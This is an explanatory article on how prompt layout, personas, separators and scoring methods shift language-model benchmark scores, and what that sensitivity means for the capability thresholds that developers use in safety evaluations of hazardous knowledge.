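# How prompts and personas change AI benchmark scores, and what this means for safety thresholds

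## What exam-style benchmarks and capability thresholds are

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually multiple choice. Researchers give the questions to an AI model and score it by the share it answers correctly. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. The companies that build them use benchmarks mainly to compare models, but also to look for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When the results suggest that a model has such an ability or is close to having it, the company adds safeguards, for instance by restricting who can use the model.

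An exam question is only part of the text a language model responds to. Someone also has to choose the instructions around the question, the layout of the options and the answer format, and the same model can score differently on the same questions when these choices change. Whether the difference matters for safety depends on how precise the score was and how close it is to the threshold at which the company would act.

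### From a question to a score

In a benchmark's data file, each question is one row holding the question, the options and a mark for the right one. Suppose a row asks which gas plants take from the air for photosynthesis, and offers oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. The model does not receive the row in that form. A program first inserts it into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that every question in the benchmark shares. A plain template gives this:

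```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used this layout for their test of hazardous knowledge. It is the default in a common piece of evaluation software, and they chose it so that every model would get the same prompt. Another evaluator might reformat the question:

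```
Question: Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis?
(1) Oxygen
(2) Carbon dioxide
(3) Nitrogen
(4) Helium
Reply with the number of the correct option and nothing else.
```

A third might keep the plain layout and add a persona, meaning a role, identity or personality that the prompt gives to the model:

```
You are a botanist with twenty years of teaching experience.

The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

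Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

All three test the same fact, and any current model would answer correctly each time. On harder questions, the way the question is presented can affect whether a model gets it right. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that a formatting change as small as replacing (A) with (1) could shift accuracy on one well-known benchmark by about 5%.

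The botanist sentence would normally go in the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. A prompt can also include a user persona, which is a description of the person asking ("I am a first-year biology student"). Templates often also include a few worked examples before the real question, an instruction to reason step by step, or a rule about the format of the final answer.

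The evaluator then has to turn the model's output into a choice of option. Li and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability of coming next as its answer, without having it write a full reply. Other evaluators let the model write freely and use a program to search the reply for an answer in the required format.

That search can fail for reasons unrelated to biology. In the biology tests described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the evaluation software told models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "LETTERS" stood for the letters of the chosen options. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection's staff removed the sign before scoring. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open model for writing code, says that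 two of the four models tested sometimes formatted their answers badly, so the team had another language model pick out the intended option.

Finally, each right answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the average is the accuracy. Some biology tests instead show a list of statements and ask for all the true ones. Reflection AI scores these by exact match, so a model that finds only three of four true statements scores 0, as does one whose reply hits the length limit before it gives an answer.

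### The benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the standard test of general knowledge. It covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, with four answer options per question. Anthropic found that some questions have wrong answer keys or no valid answer, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question, so guessing gives a score of roughly 10% instead of 25%.

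GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for capable people outside the field, even with a search engine.

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its questions ask about precursors, neighbouring topics and components of the dangerous material, but don't contain the material itself. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version Li and colleagues published at a machine learning conference has 3,668. According to the project's update notes, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, the team dropped some cybersecurity questions in April 2024 because they were too long, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. This explains at least part of the difference. Meta gives 1,273 questions for biology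 and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 of the 3,668 for cybersecurity.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether a model can give practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. The full test has 322 questions, many with images. Meta used the 101 that need only text, and reports a human expert baseline of 22%. ProtocolQA, part of a larger suite of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, uses published laboratory procedures with errors introduced. The model must work out which step to change or add so that the procedure works. According to Meta's report, ProtocolQA has 82 questions.

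On some of these tests, top models have little room left to improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, calls a benchmark highly saturated when the top models score near-perfectly. By late 2026 this is true of MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which leading models had passed 90% by the end of 2025, and nearly true of MMLU-Pro. The biology part of WMDP is approaching saturation, with GPT-4 scoring 82% in 2024 and the best open model in Meta's comparison scoring 86%. The best scores were lower in chemistry, at 76.5%, and on the text-only virology questions, at 40.7%. On ProtocolQA, every model in Meta's comparison scored below the expert baseline. Those were open models, several of them from 2025, so the strongest systems of late 2026 probably score higher. Saturation also limits how much a better prompt can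 help. If a model already answers 95% of questions correctly, a better prompt can add at most five percentage points, while a bad one can still lower the score a lot.

### Sampling error

Even with one fixed prompt, a score is only an estimate. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally hard ones would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model gets a share p of such questions right, the variance of its score on a single question is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error:

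SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For GPQA Diamond at an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198), or about 3.6 percentage points. For WMDP chemistry at 70%, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 408), or about 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, so the GPQA Diamond score is 50% give or take 7 points, and the chemistry score is 70% give or take 4.4. Meta estimated its intervals by repeatedly resampling the data and got similar margins for WMDP chemistry, between 4.2 and 4.6 points on models scoring from 65% to 77%.

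The table gives the standard error of each benchmark at an accuracy of 50%, where it is largest.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 0.5 |
| WMDP, cyber | 1,987 | 1.1 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 1.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 2.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, full | 322 | 2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 |
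| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 101 | 5.0 |
| ProtocolQA, as Meta counts it | 82 | 5.5 |

The general-knowledge tests at the top give very precise scores. The specialised tests most directly relevant to biological weapons tend to be small, so their scores are rough.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. When several share a passage or a source, the true error is larger, and Miller found one reading test where it was three times what the formula gives. Asking each question several times reduces the error by averaging out randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were included. In Miller's worked example, even unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance.

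When two prompts are compared on the same questions, much of the sampling error cancels, because questions that are hard for a model under one prompt tend to be hard under the other. Miller gives the formula for comparing two models, and it also applies to one model under two prompts. If each GPQA Diamond score has a standard error of 3.6 points and the question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 3.6 points. With two unrelated sets of questions, it would be about 5. A five-point gap between two prompts could therefore easily be due to chance on GPQA Diamond, but not on MMLU.

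None of this covers prompt sensitivity, the change in a model's score when the prompt changes but the question does not. The interval around a score shows how much the score might vary with other questions under the same template, but not with a different template.

### Thresholds, indicator scores and margins

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Developers usually describe it in words. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should define the threshold clearly while designing the test, because a dispute is far more damaging once the results are in.

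No multiple-choice exam measures that sort of ability directly. A developer can instead choose an indicator score, a benchmark result that it treats as a sign that the threshold is near, reached or ruled out. Human expert performance is a natural candidate. If a model does much worse than experts on an important task, that is some evidence that it could not stand in for one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its checklist includes whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

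The margin is the distance in percentage points between the measured score and the indicator score. If a developer adopted the 22% expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test as its indicator score, Meta's Code World Model, which scored 23.8% on the text-only questions, would have a margin of 1.8 points. (Meta did not do this; it compared its model with other open models.) The 95% interval for that score extends 6.2 points either side, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model is above or below the indicator score, and a modest prompt effect would be enough to move it across. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7%, a margin of almost 19 points, so it is much more clearly above the indicator score. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that even a significant measurement error does not matter much far from a threshold, but that close to one, a small change in a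 benchmark score may reflect real progress towards the danger.

The measured score also depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Meta, for example, tried a range of system prompts in each risk area and reported the highest result. Developers may also test a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse, because refusals can hide the model's capabilities. The effort needed depends on who might misuse the model and how much elicitation they could do themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, therefore asks developers to describe their elicitation strategy, including limits on computing time, the number of attempts and any tools.

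A prompt can lead to the wrong decision in two ways. The first is by raising a score above the threshold when the model lacks the ability the threshold is meant to detect. This can happen when an evaluator tries twenty prompts on a small benchmark and keeps the best result, because the highest of twenty noisy scores will overstate the model's ability. The developer then restricts a model without good reason, and Gekker and colleagues warn that such false alarms can also erode the trust that evaluations need when a real risk appears.

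A prompt can also keep the score below the threshold even though the model has the ability. The scoring program may misread the answer format, or the persona may lead the model to answer like a beginner. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards, and someone with a better prompt discovers the ability. The Frontier Model Forum considers a missed capability the more serious mistake and says developers may prefer to test too many models in depth rather than too few. This mistake also does the most harm to a benchmark like WMDP. Li and colleagues point out that a high score on it does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The benchmark is more useful for reassurance, because a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm. That inference depends on how well the prompt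 brought out what the model knows.

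## How layout and wording change scores

An evaluator can change a lot about a benchmark prompt without changing the question. The table shows the main kinds of change, applied to the photosynthesis question.

| Change | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | Answer: | Answer - |
| Spacing | one line break between options | two line breaks |
| Capitals | Question: | QUESTION: |
| Option labels | A. Oxygen | (1) Oxygen |
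| Option order | oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, helium | helium, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide |
| Typos | photosynthesis | photosynhtesis |
| Paraphrase | Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis? | What gas do plants absorb from the air when they photosynthesise? |

A student taking the exam would hardly notice most of these changes in layout and wording. Their measured effects on language models' scores range from zero to more than 70 percentage points, depending on the model, the benchmark and the change.

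### Why harmless changes affect the answer

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the text. Those probabilities depend on the question, but also on biases the model learned in training. For instance, a model may give the letter A a higher probability than the other letters after the word "Answer:", whatever the question is.

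Zhao and colleagues published a way of measuring such habits in 2021, which Sadrieh (2026) describes in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. They replaced the question with "N/A" and measured the probability the model gave each answer. A model without preferences would give every answer the same probability, so any difference is a bias that the evaluator can correct for on the real questions. The method corrects for a preference for answers that are frequent in the worked examples, answers that appear late in the prompt, and common words.

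If a model tends to pick one label, the order of the options affects its score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and picks A for the other 40. If A is right for 10 of those 40, the model scores 70%. Reordering the options so that A is right for only 4 of them lowers the score to 64%. The effect mostly evens out on a long test with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, but it may not on a test of 82 or 101 questions.

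*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier studies of option order, including one by Gupta and colleagues showing that reordering the answer options can lower accuracy on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues (2023) separated a preference for a label, such as the letter A, from a preference for a position, such as the first option. To correct for the label preference, they gave the model a few questions with the options in different orders, estimated how much it favoured each label, and removed that amount from its probabilities.

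When a prompt includes worked examples, usually called few-shot examples, the model continues whatever pattern they set, including accidental features of their layout. Models can also copy accidental features from a prompt that has no examples. When Romanou and colleagues put stray spaces inside words in a programming test, models copied the spaces into their code, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic was right, but the code didn't run. Under changes of this kind, the score of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 37% to under 1%.

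### FormatSpread

By 2023, researchers had noted that layout could change scores, but mostly in passing. Anthropic, for example, remarked that replacing (A) with (1) could shift MMLU accuracy by about 5%. The researcher Armen Aghajanyan reported that writing (A) instead of A raised an internal model's MMLU score by 6 to 10 points, from somewhere in the 40s. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) then introduced FormatSpread, a tool for measuring the effect systematically.

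FormatSpread starts from a grammar, a set of rules that generates plausible formats. The basic unit is a field with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields together with spaces, line breaks or symbols, or number a list of options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptor words, so capitals may change but synonyms may not. These three are equivalent:

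```
Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]

PASSAGE: [text] || ANSWER: [text]

Passage - [text]
Answer - [text]
```

The grammar also rules out combinations that people would be unlikely to write. The range of scores is meant to be what an ordinary user might get from prompts that aren't designed to make the model fail.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations. FormatSpread saves most of them by treating each format like a slot machine with an unknown payout. It begins with a rough estimate of each format's accuracy, in the form of a probability distribution. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw and tests it on a small batch of new questions. If a format has so far produced S right answers on N questions, its distribution is

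Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

where α and β express the starting estimate. The distribution narrows as N grows, so weak formats soon stop winning the draw, and most of the effort goes into telling the best ones apart. After half the budget, FormatSpread switches to looking for the worst format and reuses the results it already has. With 51,200 evaluations, it came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget evenly among the formats came within 4.

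Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 tasks from a public collection of language exercises, 19 of them multiple-choice and the rest classification. Their headline result is a 76-point gap between two equivalent formats for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, but the typical gap was much smaller. The next table gives the spreads they found in a search over 320 formats, with one worked example in the prompt.

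| Model | Median task (points) | Top quarter of tasks, at least | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

The median means that half of the 53 tasks moved GPT-3.5's score by 6.4 points or less. The maximum comes from a single task and cannot fall as researchers add tasks or formats. It shows that a very large effect is possible, but the median is a better guide to what will happen on a benchmark nobody has checked. Neither figure is enough for a developer who relies on one benchmark, because that benchmark could be an outlier. The two rows are also not fully comparable, because Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2 by which valid answer had the highest probability, and GPT-3.5 by whether its reply began with the expected answer. The second rule counts a right answer in unexpected words as wrong, so part of GPT-3.5's spread may come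 from the scoring method.

It is hard to predict which format will do well. In one of the study's tasks, writing the descriptors in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61% to 71%. In another, capitals raised it from 37% to 44%. Relabelling sentences from [I] and [II] to [A] and [B] raised accuracy on a third task from 36% to 61%. The most extreme example is a task with four types of stereotype as possible answers, where removing two colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing would give about 25%, so with the colons the model probably tended to choose a label that was rarely right.

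Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a series of small changes steadily improves a format. They made two single changes in a row and found that accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected by chance. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find the best format by changing one feature at a time. A format that suits one model may not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the lead by at least 2 points.

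### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, looked at a much narrower choice, the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark, and left the questions and examples alone. With a hash sign, the prompt has this shape:

```
[question 1] Answer:B#[question 2] Answer:C#[question 3] Answer:
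```

The researchers tested four open models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), and OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU only. The table shows the spread of scores across the 30 characters.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
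| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

On MMLU, the choice of one character in the prompt changed the open models' scores by 16 to 29 points. Sampling error can't explain this, since the standard error is at most 0.4 points. The effect was much smaller on ARC-Challenge, so its size depends on the test as well as the model. The larger Llama was more accurate than the smaller one, but its scores were no steadier overall.

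GPT-4o's 45.6-point range also overstates how much its score usually varied. It scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters, but 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon. Su and colleagues had to write a new program to extract GPT-4o's answers because the standard one failed to read them, so some of the very low scores may come from unreadable replies.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt can put any model in the lead. In their full MMLU results, this holds for only two of the three smaller models. Gemma leads with a line break and Qwen with an exclamation mark, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't lead with any of the 30 characters tested.

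To find out why the character matters, Su and colleagues used a simpler task in which the model looks up a key in a list and returns its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then measured how much the matching key influenced the model's output compared with the other keys, and found that this measure was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. A good separator apparently helps the model find the relevant part of the prompt. Line breaks are also by far the most common separator in the open training dataset the team examined, which may be why they work well. But familiarity can't fully explain the results, because the exclamation mark did about as well as the line break on the open models and was one of GPT-4o's three worst separators.

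The recommended fix is to name the separator in the prompt, with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by #". On MMLU, this raised the average score across all 30 separator characters by 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by about 3 points for each of the two Llama models. On CommonsenseQA, both Llama models gained more than 25 points.

The extra line raised the average score, but its effect on the spread between separators was mixed. On MMLU, Qwen's spread fell from about 23 points to 16, while the Llama models' spreads hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, the larger Llama's spread fell from 40 points to 18, but the smaller one's grew from 29 to 46 because the extra line helped far more with some separators than with others.

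### Brittlebench

The tests by Sclar and Su and their colleagues used mostly open models, all of which are now old. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from the second half of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open Llama and Qwen models. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it did little thinking before answering. Their main results cover six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA.

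Their changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos, delete small words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added text includes a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

A language model checked whether 2,400 altered questions, taken from the riskiest kinds of word-level change, were still answerable. It flagged five that had lost information needed for the answer.

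For each group, the table gives the loss, in percentage points, from the change that lowered scores most. The scores are averages over the six tests, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
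| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

Romanou and colleagues report that the largest fall in average performance was about 21%. This is probably the 21.6 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. When the prompt also included worked examples, the quotation marks lowered the model's score to 10.7%, well below chance. The model probably stopped answering in the required format on many questions, so the fall is weak evidence of what it knew.

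Word-level changes lowered every model's scores, but the changes were severe. In the typo test, each word had a 50% chance of being altered, a far higher error rate than a careful evaluator's prompts would have. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU from typos and an average of 4.3 points across the six tests. Its largest drop, the 6.5 points in the table, came from runs of extra spaces scattered through the text. Adding spaces only around punctuation, a milder change, lowered its score by just 0.2 points.

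Oddly, every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even a change to the spaces around punctuation. Such a uniform loss may come partly from some difference between the test runs, and Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap between two models, and most of the six had a neighbour within about three points on average, so even a small shift in scores could change the order. A better measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and near 0 when the new order is unrelated to the old. It was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Typos lowered scores more than line breaks did, but they affected the ranking less because they lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts.

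Combining changes usually lowered scores further. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's score by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes could affect the result.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over all questions and prompt versions

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question

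The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. Suppose a model faces two questions in four versions each, and answers the first question correctly in all four versions and the second in two. The total variance is 0.1875, with 0.0625 between the questions and 0.125 within them. Prompt changes then account for two thirds of the variance, a share that Romanou and colleagues call brittleness.

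This share was roughly half for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. Even a large share may correspond to a small change in score, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance of either kind. The share also includes any randomness in the model's replies, and it would rise with a harsher set of changes.

On MMLU and GPQA, prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have about the same knowledge and differ mainly in how well they handle noise. For a test as hard as GPQA, guessing is another possible reason, because a model that can't answer a question correctly may pick a different option whenever the text changes.

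### Whether newer models are steadier

In Brittlebench, the more capable models mostly lost fewer points. Averaged over the four groups of changes, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.5 points, Llama-3.1-70B lost 5.7, the later Llama-3.3-70B lost 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6. GPT-5 was an exception, losing 5.1 points, though it might have done better with more reasoning.

Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Besides the two Llama models that Su and colleagues compared, Sadrieh cites results by Cao and colleagues (2024) on the LLaMA-2 chat models. The standard deviation of scores across different wordings was 13.3 points for the smallest model and slightly higher, 15.6, for one ten times its size. Newer training methods are a more likely explanation, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

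Several effects had nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing lowered its score by at most 0.4 points, and padding with spaces or line breaks raised it by 1 to 1.5 points. Quotation marks around the prompt still lowered it by 1.9 points. That is less than the standard error of 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond at 50% accuracy, so an evaluator using that benchmark couldn't detect an effect of this size from one comparison. Only heavily damaged text still lowered the score by several points.

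Reasoning helped a little with damaged text. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without an instruction to reason step by step, on prompts with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. The damage lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without the instruction and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so the fall was 0.4 points smaller with reasoning. Both falls are smaller than those in the main results, partly because this comparison left out replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. The damaged text also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning helped so little.

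This is still thin evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. Both commercial models have successors, GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and Brittlebench didn't test hazardous knowledge. Its main results also left out changes to option order and labels, so they don't show whether the effects of those changes have faded too.

### Training models to ignore wording

If a model is sensitive to wording because it saw too little variety in training, training it on more variety should reduce that sensitivity. Su and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training Llama-3.2-3B with randomly chosen separators, and found no consistent benefit. But after ordinary training, the same model's MMLU score varied by only about 1 point across the 30 separators, so there was very little sensitivity to remove.

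Sadrieh ran a larger comparison on four models from two families. He first looked at whether some wordings are simply better than others. Imagine two questions and two prompts, where each prompt gets a different question right. Both prompts score 50%, so the spread in the overall score is zero, although every single answer depends on the prompt. Sadrieh measures this with

interaction = 1 − (spread of the overall score) / (average spread on single questions)

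In the example, the interaction is 100%. It would be 0% if one prompt were best on every question and another were worst on every question. In his tests it averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on some tasks. Much of the instability therefore cancels out in the overall score, which may be one reason paraphrasing had so little effect on the averages in Brittlebench.

Developers usually try to make a model less sensitive to wording by training it on several wordings of each instruction. For each wording, the training program calculates a gradient, which specifies how much to raise or lower each weight in the model. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Standard training averages the gradients, which cancelled about a fifth of their size.

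His first method, Prompt-TIES, deals with the conflict in three steps. It keeps only the largest adjustments from each wording, determines for each weight whether the upward or downward adjustments have the larger total, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. The second, Prompt-DARE, instead drops adjustments at random in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

When training adjusted all of a model's weights, Sadrieh's methods nearly halved the variance of a question's score across wordings, with little loss of accuracy. For a question marked right or wrong, that is roughly the difference in variance between answering correctly for 80% of wordings and for 91%. Mixing several wordings into the training data raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce this variance. Two more elaborate methods, which reward a model for giving similar outputs or forming similar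 internal representations across wordings, did worse than both mixing and Sadrieh's methods. Sadrieh attributes this to gains on the training data that didn't carry over to the test data.

The improvement requires more memory, since the program must store a separate gradient for every wording. It also requires retraining the model, so an outside evaluator who has only the finished model must still deal with whatever sensitivity it has.

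## How scoring rules and refusals change scores

How an evaluator marks a model's answers can change its score by more than ten points, without any retraining. Marking includes deciding how to handle refusals, which are common when a question seems to be about weapons or hacking.

### Five scoring methods

Three common scoring methods use the model's probabilities and need no written reply. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) calls them symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring.

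Symbol scoring, which Li and colleagues used for WMDP, puts all four options in the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their letters. The model earns the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, even if its most likely next word is not a letter.

Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' text. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the evaluator corrects for length. For example, on the earlier photosynthesis question, a model might give "Oxygen" a probability of 0.35, "Carbon" 0.30, and "dioxide" 0.90 after "Carbon". "Carbon dioxide" then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, so "Oxygen" scores higher. The length correction takes the square root for a two-word option, which raises "Carbon dioxide" to 0.52, while "Oxygen" stays at 0.35.

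In cloze scoring, the evaluator puts one option at a time after the question, without listing the others, and compares how probable the model rates each as a continuation. With no answer letters in the prompt, the model can't favour one letter over another, but it also can't compare the options or rule any out, so this is a somewhat different test.

The other two methods need a written reply. In pattern matching, a program searches the reply for an answer in a set format. In model grading, a second language model checks whether the reply agrees with the answer key. The table shows how two patterns and a grading model score five possible replies to the photosynthesis question, where the right answer is B.

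| Reply | "Answer:" plus a letter | First A, B, C or D standing alone | Grading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: B | right | right | right |
| It's (B). | wrong | right | right |
| Carbon dioxide. | wrong | wrong | right |
| A plant takes in carbon dioxide, so B. | wrong | wrong | right |
| Answer: C | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **20%** | **40%** | **80%** |

The looser pattern fails on the fourth reply because the program mistakes the word "A" for option A. Good evaluation software avoids errors this simple, but the dollar signs caused a similar one in Reflection AI's biology tests.

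### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The company's staff ran several models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

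The original code used symbol scoring, which gave the point if the right letter was the most probable of the four. HELM had the model generate its answer and gave the point only for the right letter. A model whose most likely next word was "Zygote" scored 0 under HELM but could still score 1 under the original code. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the option's text.

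| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B lost 15 points under the Harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it beat by at least 6 points under the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored close to chance under the other programs, gained 7 points. So no fixed correction could convert one program's scores into another's.

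The prompts also differed slightly, as the Harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added "Choices:" before the options. These differences probably explain little of the gap, since Alzahrani and colleagues later removed the subject name for 11 other models and no score moved by more than 0.6 points.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the original code. MMLU scores were still hard to compare, and in 2024 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched a separate MMLU leaderboard. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), CRFM promised standardised prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction so that others could check how each score was produced.

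### How far leaderboard ranks moved

Alzahrani and colleagues ran MMLU on 11 open models from 2023, changing one thing at a time, including the order of the options, their labels, the worked examples and the scoring method. The scores below are for four of the models under the three probability-based scoring methods, without worked examples.

| Model | Symbol (%) | Hybrid (%) | Cloze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
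| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 59.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.4 | 55.1 | 48.7 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Yi-34B scored 24 points lower with cloze scoring than with symbol scoring, while Llama-2-7B scored only 1 point lower. The gap between the best and worst of the 11 models shrank from 32 points to 9. Yi-34B stayed first, but Yi-6B fell from third to eighth, and 13 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order.

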